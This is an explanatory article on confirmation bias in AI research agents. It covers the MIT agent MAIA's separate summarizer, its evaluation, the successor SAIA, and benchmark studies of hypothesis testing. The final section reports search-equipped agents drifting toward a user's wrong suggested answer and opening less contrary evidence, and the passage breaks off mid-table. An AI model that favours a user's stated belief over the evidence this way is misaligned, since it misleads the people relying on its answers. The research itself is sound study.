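# Confirmation bias in AI research agents and the use of a separate model instance to summarize results

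## What is confirmation bias, and how could an AI research agent have it?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or report evidence in a way that favours a hypothesis one already holds, beyond what the evidence warrants. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than sixty years. It can also arise in AI research agents, which are language models that repeatedly propose hypotheses, run experiments with tools and interpret the results. Because the agent interprets its own experiments, it may take the results as support for its original hypothesis. One proposed remedy is to give the results to a separate summarizer, a second copy of the model that describes them without having seen the hypothesis. The best-known system with such a component is MAIA, an agent that researchers at MIT built in 2024.

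### How a research agent works

Research agents work in a loop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simple version, modelled on Andrej Karpathy's program autoresearch. The agent proposes a change to a training script (the code that trains another model), edits the script, runs it for a fixed number of minutes and reads the score. It keeps the change if the score has improved and restores the earlier version if the score has got worse. Either way, it logs the hypothesis, the result and its reasoning, and uses the log when it proposes the next hypothesis.

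In that loop, the agent's interpretation depends mostly on a single number. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) notes in its overview of the field that other systems also analyse results and write reports. Agents in those systems have to describe what a chart or a set of examples shows, which leaves more room for a biased interpretation.

The agent's language model produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. Training fixes the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine how it responds to a given input. An instance is one running conversation with the model, and its context is all the text and images the model has as input when it produces its next output. Two instances can have the same weights but different contexts, and nothing one writes affects the other unless a person or a program copies it across.

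Such copying is routine because agents need a memory. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tests one hypothesis at a time and logs each one with its motivation, the exact change and the result. This log is the agent's main memory from one session to the next. The system in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) resets the conversation after every round of experiments, then adds the accumulated memory to the next one as background, so each round starts with the old conclusions already in the conversation. A fresh instance will still know the hypothesis if the material it receives includes it.

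### What the term covers

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), the standard review of the psychology, defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". Nickerson reserves the term mainly for people who build a one-sided case without noticing, unlike a barrister, who does so on purpose. He also finds that people show this bias for hypotheses in which they have no personal stake, so it does not depend on pride or wishful thinking. A research agent can "hold" a hypothesis in the modest sense that the hypothesis is in its context, and everything it writes next depends on that context.

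An agent can also favour the belief that a hypothesis is false. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that declared its hypothesis refuted, correctly objected that its artificial data might be harder than real data, and then dismissed the objection on irrelevant grounds.

The bias can enter an investigation at three places.

- **The choice of test.** An investigator can pick experiments that are likely to agree with the hypothesis whether or not it is true. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that developers now routinely release an agent's code and results, but that neither shows whether the experiment could have falsified the hypothesis. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) lists a related failure in literature search, where an agent circles within one cluster of papers that cite each other and selects what supports its current view.
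- **The reading of the result.** Nickerson describes an experiment by Darley and Gross in which two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking a test. The group that believed the child came from a well-off family rated her abilities above her grade level. The group that believed the opposite rated the same performance below it.
- **The choice of what to report.** Robert Millikan, who won a Nobel prize for measuring the charge of the electron, published 58 of his 107 observations and, on Nickerson's account, left out those that did not fit.

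Fixing one of these problems can leave the other two in place. Careful interpretation does not fix a test that could only have come out one way, and neither careful interpretation nor a fair test helps if unfavourable results go unreported.

### Wason's task and the positive test strategy

The best-known experiment on how people choose tests uses a number puzzle. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that these fit a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, the students wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

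Six of the 29 students got the rule right the first time they announced one, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. One 19-year-old tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5, was told each time that her numbers fit the rule, and announced that the rule was to keep adding two. All four sets fit both her rule and the true rule, so she could not tell from the answers which was correct. The six who succeeded tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule. Those who went wrong tried fewer than four, and far fewer of their sets departed from the reasons they had already given. In 16 of 31 cases, students who had been told a rule was wrong still proposed another set that fit it.

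Wason himself compared writing down a set of numbers to doing an experiment, and the answer to the experiment's result. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) gave the task to language models and likewise places the bias it studies in how they select evidence rather than in how they interpret it.

*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) shows that a good investigator does not necessarily need to test cases where the hypothesis predicts a "no". The paper calls the students' habit the positive test strategy, which means examining cases that should have the property of interest and checking whether they do. Such a test can fail, and in a task with error-free answers one failure refutes the hypothesis. It never fails in the 2-4-6 task because Wason deliberately designed the task so that the student's guess lies entirely inside the true rule, since every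 set that goes up by two also goes up. If the guess were "increasing numbers" and the rule were "consecutive even numbers", a positive test such as 1 2 3 would get a "no" and refute the guess.

For rare properties the positive test is usually the better one. Write *t* for "the case has the property" and *h* for "the hypothesis predicts that it does". A positive test exposes an error with probability P(not *t* | *h*), and a negative test with probability P(*t* | not *h*). If the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as really have the property, Klayman and Ha's formula reduces to

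P(not *t* | *h*) = P(*t* | not *h*) × (1 − P(*t*)) / P(*t*)

The last factor is greater than 1 whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property. Suppose 100 of 1,000 compounds kill a certain bacterium, and a hypothesis predicts that 100 compounds will kill it, 60 of them correctly. Testing a compound predicted to kill it reveals an error 40% of the time. Testing one of the other 900 reveals an error about 4% of the time, because 40 of them also kill the bacterium. Much the same is true when measurements are noisy, provided the tester allows for the errors that even the best available rule would make.

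Nickerson accepts much of this but keeps the older label. He replies that people seldom choose a case in order to rule a hypothesis out, and that when a positive test does refute one, the tester has learned something without looking for it. That is a fair point about human intentions, but it matters less for an agent, where one can ask directly whether the experiment had a real chance of going against the hypothesis. An agent that tries a change because it expects the score to rise is running a positive test, and the test is legitimate because the score may fall. The agent makes a mistake when it counts a result as support even though the result would have looked the same if the hypothesis were false.

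### How uninformative results turn into confidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the proper weight of a result. In its odds form it reads

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the result is known. The likelihood ratio is P(result | hypothesis true) / P(result | hypothesis false). A ratio of 3 triples the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged because the result was equally likely either way. Nickerson cites several studies in which people considered only the numerator of this ratio. In some of them, participants drew beads from a bag and grew more confident about its contents even when the colour drawn was equally probable under the rival hypothesis.

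Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1:1 on its hypothesis and runs four experiments, each with a true likelihood ratio of 1. It reads every result as slightly favourable, with a ratio of 1.5.

| Results seen | Correct odds | Agent's odds | Agent's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 1:1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1:1 | 1.5:1 | 60% |
| 2 | 1:1 | 2.25:1 | 69% |
| 3 | 1:1 | 3.38:1 | 77% |
| 4 | 1:1 | 5.06:1 | 84% |

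The agent ends about 84 per cent sure, even though it has learned nothing. Each misreading is small enough to pass for a judgement call, but the errors all favour the same conclusion, so their effects multiply. Four more experiments of the same kind would raise its confidence to 96 per cent.

Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, built a formal model of how this happens. Observers in the model receive signals for state A, signals for state B and ambiguous signals. They interpret each ambiguous signal as support for whichever state they currently think more likely, store that interpretation and forget that the signal was ambiguous. The economists call this double updating. In their example, A is true, each clear signal doubles or halves the odds of A, and two observers see the same eight periods: three signals for A, one for B, three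 ambiguous and one blank. The observer who starts 75 per cent sure of A ends at 99 per cent, while the one who starts at 25 per cent ends at 14 per cent. If the second observer had ignored the ambiguous signals, as Bayes' rule requires here, they would have ended at 57 per cent. Fryer and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which more than 600 people read research summaries on climate change and the death penalty. Participants' prior beliefs predicted how they interpreted the summaries.

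An agent's log could work the same way. If the agent writes "supports the hypothesis" beside an ambiguous chart and later reads only the note, it may treat its earlier guess as data.

### When distrust of a surprising result is justified

A good reader can reasonably doubt surprising results more than expected ones. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend in Berkeley who is easy to believe when she reports a coyote outside her house, but not when she reports a polar bear. A sensible listener would conclude that she is probably mistaken about the polar bear, but would also become very slightly less sure that there are none in Berkeley. Physicists who measure something travelling faster than light are likewise right to check their instruments first.

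Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024), in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, model such cases numerically. A reliable source is right 75 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 50 per cent, and the reader does not know which kind this source is. If the reader starts out 80 per cent sure of a hypothesis and 50 per cent sure that the source is reliable, then after one contrary report Bayes' rule lowers belief in the hypothesis to about 71 per cent and trust in the source to about 41 per cent. Both changes are rational. The reader trusts the source less because its report contradicts a hypothesis they already thought likely, but they also become less sure of the hypothesis.

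The mistake comes next, when the reader forgets that their lowered trust in the source depends partly on their belief in the hypothesis. They then treat the source's poor standing as an independent fact and use it to dismiss the next contrary report, so the prior counts twice. Pilgrim and colleagues argue that people forget such dependencies because nobody could keep track of them all.

An agent that puts the odds of a predicted effect at 4:1 may reasonably guess that an ambiguous chart shows the effect, but that guess rests only on its prior. If the agent then counts the guess as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, its odds rise to 16:1, or a probability of 94 per cent, even though the chart favoured neither side.

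A separate summarizer could interrupt this step. Its context doesn't include the hypothesis, so it has to describe the chart from the chart itself and whatever expectations the shared weights supply. The agent's prior can then enter once, when the first instance weighs the description. However, the summarizer may lack the background that would justify distrusting a faulty measurement. Of the three places where the bias enters, a separate summarizer can directly affect only the reading of the result, and only part of that, because the first instance still decides what the description implies for its hypothesis. The summarizer can't affect the choice of test, which the agent makes before there is anything to summarize. The first instance also decides what to report, unless the system's designers publish the summaries alongside its conclusions.

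## How does MAIA's separate summarizer work, and was it tested?

MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, is a research agent that runs experiments on other AI models to study what happens inside them when they produce an output. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues built it on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes text and images as input. They gave MAIA a separate summarizer to limit confirmation bias, but their paper, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), doesn't compare MAIA with and without the summarizer.

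### How MAIA investigates a neuron

Vision models consist of many small units called neurons. Each neuron responds to an image with a number, called its activation, which is high when the image contains whatever the neuron detects. MAIA's main task is to find out what a neuron detects and describe it in words.

The agent does this by writing short Python programs that call functions the researchers supplied. One function measures a neuron's activation on any set of images and returns a copy of each image with everything darkened except the regions that drove the activation. Another finds the 15 photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, that activate the neuron most. A third generates new pictures from a text prompt, and a fourth edits existing ones.

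*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, an article from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that built MAIA, describes this process for one neuron. MAIA began with the ImageNet photographs, which showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. It proposed that the neuron responded to facial expressions, chins or neckties. A formal portrait usually contains all three, so MAIA generated and edited pictures to test each hypothesis separately. When it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the activation rose. A neuron that responded to chins should have changed little, so this result favoured neckties with a likelihood ratio well above 1. Rott Shaham and colleagues also show MAIA adding a bow tie to a pet and to a child to check that the response did not depend on who was wearing it.

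After each experiment, MAIA revises a written list of hypotheses and writes the next program. When it is confident of the answer, it stops, describes the neuron and gives it a short label.

The picture tools are unreliable, which makes the results harder to interpret. The image generator sometimes draws a flag when the prompt specifies a flagpole without one. The editing tool sometimes fails to remove an object or changes the wrong one. The researchers instruct MAIA to request replacements ("replace the bowtie with a plain shirt") because these work better than removals, but they still saw failures lead to wrong answers. MAIA therefore has to check what each picture shows, and it does so with access to its original request and expected result.

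### The two describing tools

MAIA can get a description from outside its own conversation with two functions, `describe_images` and `summarize_images`. They work as follows:

1. MAIA's program passes a list of images to the function. For `describe_images` it also passes a title for each image.
2. The function calls a new instance of GPT-4V. This instance has the same weights as the agent but "no knowledge of experimental history".
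3. With `describe_images`, the new instance describes the bright regions of each image in turn. With `summarize_images`, it describes what the whole set has in common.
4. The text goes back to MAIA, which interprets it with its hypotheses still in context.

The tools could help most when an image does not match MAIA's prompt. Suppose MAIA is testing whether a neuron responds to a flagpole without a flag, and it prompts the image generator for a bare pole. The generator draws a flag anyway, and the activation is high. Because MAIA requested a bare pole, it may overlook the flag and conclude that the pole is enough. The summarizer has not seen that request, so it is more likely to mention the flag.

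However, neither function takes activation values as input. The summarizer can report that one picture shows a bow tie and another a plain collar, but not that the neuron responded much more strongly to the bow tie. MAIA has to match the descriptions to the activation values itself, and that comparison provides the evidence for or against a hypothesis.

How blind the summarizer is also depends on whether it sees the image titles. In the worked examples in Rott Shaham and colleagues' appendix, the titles are the prompts MAIA used to generate the images, such as "a dog standing on the grass". According to the documentation, the function uses the titles to label the descriptions in the text it returns. The appendix does not include the message that the function sends to the new instance, so it is unclear whether the instance receives the title with the image. In the flagpole case, an instance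 that sees only the image can contradict the title, and MAIA would then get back "flagpole without a flag" next to a description of a flag. If the instance has also read the title, it might simply repeat it.

The pictures can also reveal MAIA's hypothesis to the summarizer. If MAIA generates ten pictures of bow ties and asks what they have in common, the natural answer is bow ties. The darkened copies reduce this problem because the summarizer is supposed to describe only the regions that activated the neuron. If the collar is the bright region in all ten pictures, a careful description would mention the collar. But MAIA's program decides which copies to send, and in one of the printed examples it passes `describe_images` the generated pictures without darkening them. A description of those pictures covers everything MAIA asked the generator for, whether or not the neuron responded to it.

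### What the agent still decides

MAIA also decides when to use the summarizer. Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that it used the summarizer when earlier hypotheses had failed or when the images combined several things in complex ways. Those are sensible times to use it, but confirmation bias is most dangerous when a result appears to agree with the hypothesis, and an agent that sees nothing wrong then has little reason to request a second description.

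MAIA also chooses which results to keep. The researchers ask it to log results at the end of each experiment, and any it does not log are unavailable in later experiments. Its log can therefore be one-sided even if the descriptions in it are accurate.

The researchers also tried to limit the bias through MAIA's instructions. In the user prompt, they ask MAIA to summarize what the activating images have in common in a way "not influenced by previous hypotheses". They then ask it to write several hypotheses, both general and specific, and to test all of them. Unlike the summarizer, MAIA writes its summary with the earlier hypotheses still in its context.

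Another instruction in the same prompt may work against this aim: "Only update your hypotheses if image activation values are higher than previous experiments." This makes sense if the goal is to find whatever activates the neuron most. But suppose MAIA's hypothesis is that a neuron responds to bow ties, and a new picture of a bow tie produces almost no activation. That result counts against the hypothesis, yet on a literal reading MAIA should leave its list of hypotheses unchanged. The log can also include an instruction to continue experimenting if activations are below a threshold set by the ImageNet photographs. One very high activation therefore allows MAIA to change its hypothesis and also removes an explicit reason to keep experimenting.

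The example of confirmation bias in the paper's appendix fits that pattern. MAIA generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more strongly than the ImageNet photographs had. It then stopped and gave a label specific to that picture, without checking whether a more general label would fit as well. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that this happens in some runs. They do not examine whether the instructions contribute to it, so the instructions' role remains a guess.

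A separate summarizer would probably not have prevented the mistake. It would have correctly described an underwater scene, and MAIA would still have had only one picture as evidence. MAIA needed to run another experiment, for example with the same objects out of the water. MIT CSAIL distinguishes confirmation bias, in which MAIA sometimes wrongly confirms its initial hypothesis, from premature conclusions based on minimal evidence. By that distinction, the paper's one worked example of confirmation bias is a premature conclusion, and the paper has no worked example in which MAIA misreads a picture because of its initial hypothesis.

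### How the researchers evaluated MAIA

The evaluation measured the quality of MAIA's final labels. Rott Shaham and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of three vision models: ResNet-152, which classifies images; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and CLIP, which learned to match images with text. They compared MAIA with MILAN, an earlier system that labels a neuron from the photographs that activate it most, without running further experiments. For a quarter of the neurons, they also had labels from eight interpretability researchers who used MAIA's tools.

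A good label should predict which new images will activate the neuron. To test the labels, a language model read each one and wrote seven image prompts that should produce a high activation if the label was right, and seven unrelated prompts. Three sources of labels gave a pool of 42 prompts per neuron. For each label, another instance then chose the seven prompts from the pool that fitted the label best and the seven that fitted it worst. The researchers generated images from the chosen prompts and measured the neuron's response. Pooling the prompts can reveal incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to both trains and dogs but is labeled "trains", the instance may choose a dog prompt as a poor fit, and the neuron will then respond strongly to the resulting image.

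In a separate experiment, people read a label and picked which of four sets of photographs would activate the neuron strongly. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Measure | Vision model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation on best-fitting images | ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| | DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| | CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
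| Correct choices by people | ResNet-152 | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| | DINO | 48% | 67% | 81% |
| | CLIP | 57% | 65% | 70% |

MAIA did better than MILAN throughout, and on two of the three models its labels predicted activations about as well as the experts' did. People still found the experts' labels more useful, most clearly for DINO. CLIP-Dissect, which like MILAN runs no follow-up experiments, scored close to MAIA on ResNet-152 (3.37) and CLIP (3.36) but far lower on DINO (0.44).

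No one knows exactly what a real neuron responds to, so the researchers also built 85 synthetic ones from image-recognition software. Some responded to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges chose which of two labels better matched the true description of each neuron. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73 per cent of trials and to the human experts' in 53 per cent. They preferred the experts' labels to MILAN's in 83 per cent.

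These good results are for MAIA as a whole and don't show how much each part contributed. To find out which parts mattered, Rott Shaham and colleagues ran three ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component. In one, MAIA had only the ImageNet photographs. In another, it had only generated images. In the third, the researchers replaced the image generator, Stable Diffusion, with the stronger DALL-E 3. Both restricted versions did worse on average than the full system, and DALL-E 3 improved the overall results. None of the three ablations removed `describe_images` or `summarize_images`.

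A direct test would run MAIA on the same neurons with a summarizer that has not seen the hypotheses, with one that has, and with no summarizer. If the uninformed summarizer led to better labels than the informed one, the gain would come from the blinding rather than from having an extra description to read. Comparing past runs with and without the tools would not be enough, because MAIA called them when it was having difficulty. Those runs would tend to involve harder neurons, so the tools could look useless or harmful even if they helped.

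One of the paper's applications includes a comparison that looks closer to such a test. The researchers trained an image classifier on pictures in which each of four dog breeds usually appeared against its own kind of background, so the classifier came to rely partly on the background. They then looked for neurons that responded to the breed itself. MAIA experimented on 50 neurons and kept 22, and a classifier that used only those reached 83.7 per cent accuracy on pictures with the backgrounds switched. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4V label each neuron using only the images that activated it most, and kept the 23 whose labels concerned dogs. A classifier that used those 23 reached 69.0 per cent, about the same as one that used 22 neurons chosen at random (70.5 per cent).

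In that comparison, GPT-4V had no hypothesis to defend, and it did much worse than an agent that had one. But a photograph of a labrador on a beach can't show whether a neuron responds to the labrador or the beach, and GPT-4V had no chance to test the dog against a different background. The result shows that experiments are valuable, but it doesn't show which model should describe their results.

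MIT CSAIL states that the researchers built the summarizer to mitigate confirmation bias, and they did not present the bias as solved. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe the two tools in the same words in the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning version of their paper and in the February 2025 revision. In both, they write that MAIA still needs human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples. The revision's impact statement adds that people must supervise MAIA to catch such mistakes. MAIA already had the summarizer when they wrote this, so they regarded it as a partial remedy at most.

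### A later agent that tests its own conclusions

An overlapping team later built SAIA, a successor to MAIA that added a different safeguard (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*). SAIA looks for features that a vision model relies on when it should not. For example, it found that CLIP recognizes teachers partly by their classrooms.

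SAIA first experiments much as MAIA does and reaches a conclusion. A separate instance then writes ten image prompts that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. An image generator produces the pictures, and the vision model scores them. If the average scores of the two groups are too close together, SAIA looks for what its conclusion missed and starts a new round of experiments. In one run, SAIA first concluded that a model recognized teddy bears best in educational settings. In the new pictures, bears that a child was playing with scored highest, whatever the setting.

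The instance that writes the prompts has to know the conclusion, and so does SAIA when it examines the scores. The instructions for examining the scores attribute the hypothesis to "a fellow scientist", which may make it easier to criticize but does not hide it. They also ask SAIA to group all the high-scoring pictures together, whether or not it expected them to score high. The safeguard therefore comes from testing the conclusion on new data that could contradict it, rather than from blinding. The underwater example lacked such a test.

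SAIA kept both of MAIA's describing tools, but its summarizer no longer shares the agent's weights. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the descriptions, while the agent runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues did not test the effect of this change. Their main comparison was with a MAIA-style agent that had the same tools and underlying model but did not check its conclusions on new pictures.

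SAIA and a MAIA-style agent were tested on 130 models, each built with a known reliance, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach in the background. SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' scores better than the MAIA-style agent's conclusions did. They also did better than the best of ten independent runs of that agent, so the improvement did not come just from having more attempts. A smaer set of ten models each relied on two features. Five gave high scores only when both features were present, and SAIA identified both in four of them. The other five gave high scores when either feature was present, and SAIA identified both in one of them. The MAIA-style agent did not identify both features in any of the ten.

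Access to a separate summarizer was therefore not enough for the MAIA-style agent to succeed on these ten models. The summarizer may still have helped on other models, but this comparison cannot show whether it did, because both agents had it.

Li and colleagues also describe a source of bias that new pictures reduced but did not remove. Some of their test models had unusual preferences, such as an apron detector that scored aprons higher on men. SAIA's conclusions were less accurate for these models than for those with the stereotypical preference, although they improved over successive rounds. The researchers think this is probably because the underlying language model's own expectations introduce confirmation bias. A new instance of the same model would share those expectations.

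### Reading fixed results against running new experiments

More recent evidence comes from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), by Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, again including Rott Shaham. They studied circuits, which are groups of components in a language model that together perform a task. One such task is completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers had already published explanations of what each component does in six such circuits. Haklay and colleagues gave the components to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to work out their functions.

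The agent began with some precomputed results, then proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its view, averaging 4.5 rounds per component. For comparison, the researchers gave a one-shot system with the same underlying model a fixed set of results from the same kinds of experiment, and it explained each component in a single pass. Another model, GPT-5, then matched each explanation to one of the published ones. The two systems did about equally well, and neither was consistently as good as the published analyses.

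Like a separate summarizer, the one-shot system reads the results without having proposed a hypothesis beforehand. It did about as well as the agent, even though it could not design experiments to answer its own questions. This could happen if the agent tends to misread later results in light of its early guesses, which would cancel out the benefit of its additional experiments.

The tie could have other explanations. The fixed results may have contained most of the necessary information, so that further experiments added little. The scoring may also have been too coarse to show a difference, because each circuit had only two to seven published explanations to match. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude could recite the published account of at least one circuit from memory and make good guesses about others. Both systems could use that knowledge, which would bring their scores closer together.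 When the researchers scrambled the experimental results for the memorized circuit, both systems eventually did much worse, so memory does not explain everything, but their scores hardly fell with moderate scrambling.

The published explanations were not entirely reliable either. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but it attended most strongly to that word in only 42 per cent of 150 new examples. An agent that noticed this would be marked down for a correct finding. To avoid relying on published answers, Haklay and colleagues devised a second measure. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good analysis should group components that can be swapped. On this measure, the agent had the higher average for two of the five circuits tested, and the one-shot system had the higher average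 for the other three. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

Even a clearly higher score for the one-shot system would not have tested MAIA's summarizer. The two systems used different experiments, and only one had earlier hypotheses, so either difference could have affected the scores. The one-shot system also drew the final conclusion itself, whereas in MAIA the agent that proposed the hypothesis does this.

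## Do language models favour evidence that fits their hypothesis?

Many language models favour evidence that fits their hypothesis, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models and tasks, and several recent models show no sign of it when they search for evidence. The MAIA and SAIA experiments could not isolate the effect of holding a hypothesis. Other researchers have isolated it using tasks with a known answer. They record the model's current hypothesis, or supply one, and measure what the model does next.

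### Choosing tests in a number game

*Failing to Falsify* adapts Wason's 2-4-6 task. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, it states its current guess at the rule, proposes three new numbers and is told whether they fit the rule. The opening numbers always fit four different rules, such as "all odd" and "the middle number is the largest", and any of the four may be the hidden one. Each model played 80 games.

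The model states a guess before each test, so the researchers could check whether the test agreed with it by turning the guess into a short program and running it on the proposed numbers. They tested eight models in eleven set-ups, with three of the models run both with and without written reasoning before each answer. Between 58 and 88 per cent of the tests fitted the model's own guess. By contrast, Wason's most successful students averaged 1.79 conflicting tests for every one that fitted.

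The researchers also tried two prompts that psychologists developed for people. Think-in-Opposites is an instruction to pick one property of the last test and propose numbers with the opposite property. Dual-Goal is an instruction to find two rules, called DAX and MED, where MED covers everything that DAX excludes. The feedback is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", so neither answer sounds like a failure. The table shows the six set-ups with written reasoning.

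| Model | Tests that fitted the guess (standard prompt) | Rule found: standard prompt | Rule found: Think-in-Opposites | Rule found: Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84% | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 76% | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | 74% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 73% | 78% | 78% |

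On average, these six found the rule in 42 per cent of games with the standard prompt, 55 per cent with Think-in-Opposites and 57 per cent with Dual-Goal. The five set-ups without written reasoning gained little from Think-in-Opposites and did slightly worse with Dual-Goal.

Models that tested against their own guesses more often also tended to find the rule more often, but other abilities matter too. With written reasoning, Qwen3-32B found more rules (41 per cent, against 33 without it) even though more of its tests fitted its guess (88 per cent against 67). The Think-in-Opposites prompt also includes instructions for varying the tests, which could help for reasons unrelated to bias. QwQ-32B improved by nine points with this prompt, although its share of confirming tests hardly changed.

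The researchers then trained Qwen3 models on tests the same models had produced with Think-in-Opposites. The trained models did about as well with the standard prompt as the originals had with Think-in-Opposites. Training the 8B model on the 32B model's tests almost tripled its success rate.

Some of the improvement carried over to competition mathematics, where the models could retry up to five times after learning that an answer was wrong. The trained 8B model eventually solved 60 per cent of the problems in one set, compared with 33 per cent for the original model. The 32B model's gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The mathematics result is weaker evidence about confirmation bias than the number game result, because a model can repeat a wrong solution for many reasons.

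This experiment measures only which tests the models choose. The hidden rules were mostly broad, and Klayman and Ha showed that confirming tests are least useful when the rule is broad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, was the strongest tested and still favoured confirming tests. The experiment included no leading model from 2026.

### Preferring "or" rules to "and" rules

A model can also favour one kind of hypothesis before it has seen any evidence. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* using the Blicket Test, a task from developmental psychology in which certain objects, called blickets, turn on a machine. Under an "or" rule, any one blicket is enough, while under an "and" rule, all of them must be on the machine. The agent moves objects on and off the machine for up to 32 steps and then says which ones are blickets.

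With *N* objects and two possible rules there are 2^(*N*+1) hypotheses, or 512 for eight objects. If all the remaining hypotheses are equally likely, the value of a test is

information gained = log₂(hypotheses before the test / hypotheses after it)

A test that halves the number of hypotheses yields one bit of information. GX-Chen and colleagues wrote a program that always took the step with the highest expected information gain. It solved both kinds of rule perfectly in a similar number of steps. The language models did worse on "and" rules, and all of them struggled when the number of objects rose from four to eight. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 sometimes ruled out hypotheses more slowly than an agent that moved objects at random.

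To find out whether poor tests were the only problem, GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the program's own record of tests and results. Every model improved on "and" rules, so poor tests had caused some of the errors. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse on "and" rules than on "or" rules, so there were also problems in how models read the results.

Here the favoured hypothesis comes from the model's training, so the agent can favour it without having written it down. Adults show a similar preference for "or" rules, and the researchers suggest that models learn this preference from text that adults wrote. A separate summarizer with the same weights would probably have the same preference.

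GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias by having the model generate many different hypotheses, removing duplicates, giving the rest equal weight, and then telling the model to take actions that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses at the start, the agent did as well on "and" rules as on "or" rules. In *Failing to Falsify*, Think-in-Opposites also helped on a version of this task that added "exactly one of these" rules, raising the success rate of Qwen3-32B with written reasoning from 57 to 86 per cent.

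*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and with human adults. Each trial had four objects, two of them blickets, and a correct answer had to identify the blickets and the rule.

| Participant | "And" rule solved | "Or" rule solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
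| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Human adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |

GPT-5 had almost no gap, so a capable model can largely avoid this bias, at least with four objects. The other models still had a clear gap.

The human results also suggest that separating the reader from the experimenter may have a drawback. On "and" rules, 69 per cent of participants who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who only watched a partner's tests and results. The watchers had the same data but had not chosen it to answer their own questions. A summarizer is in a similar position, although it only has to describe the results.

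### Searching after a wrong suggestion

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how an agent behaves when it starts with a wrong answer in its context. They wrote 200 small collections of documents about fictional people and events, each with a question such as who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". In each collection, three records from the time supported the correct author and three later ones named the wrong author. The agent could search by keyword and open full documents, up to a limit of eight actions.

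In one condition the agent received only the question. In the other, the user added that they believed the wrong author was the answer but were not sure, and asked the agent to check. Xiao and Yu compared three rates between the conditions:

- **Accuracy:** how often the agent's final answer was correct.
- **Surfacing:** how often at least one document supporting the correct answer appeared in the search results.
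- **Opening:** how often the agent opened at least one such document.

The table shows how far each rate fell, in percentage points, when the user suggested the wrong answer. A negative number means the rate rose.

| Model | Accuracy | Surfacing | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
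| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
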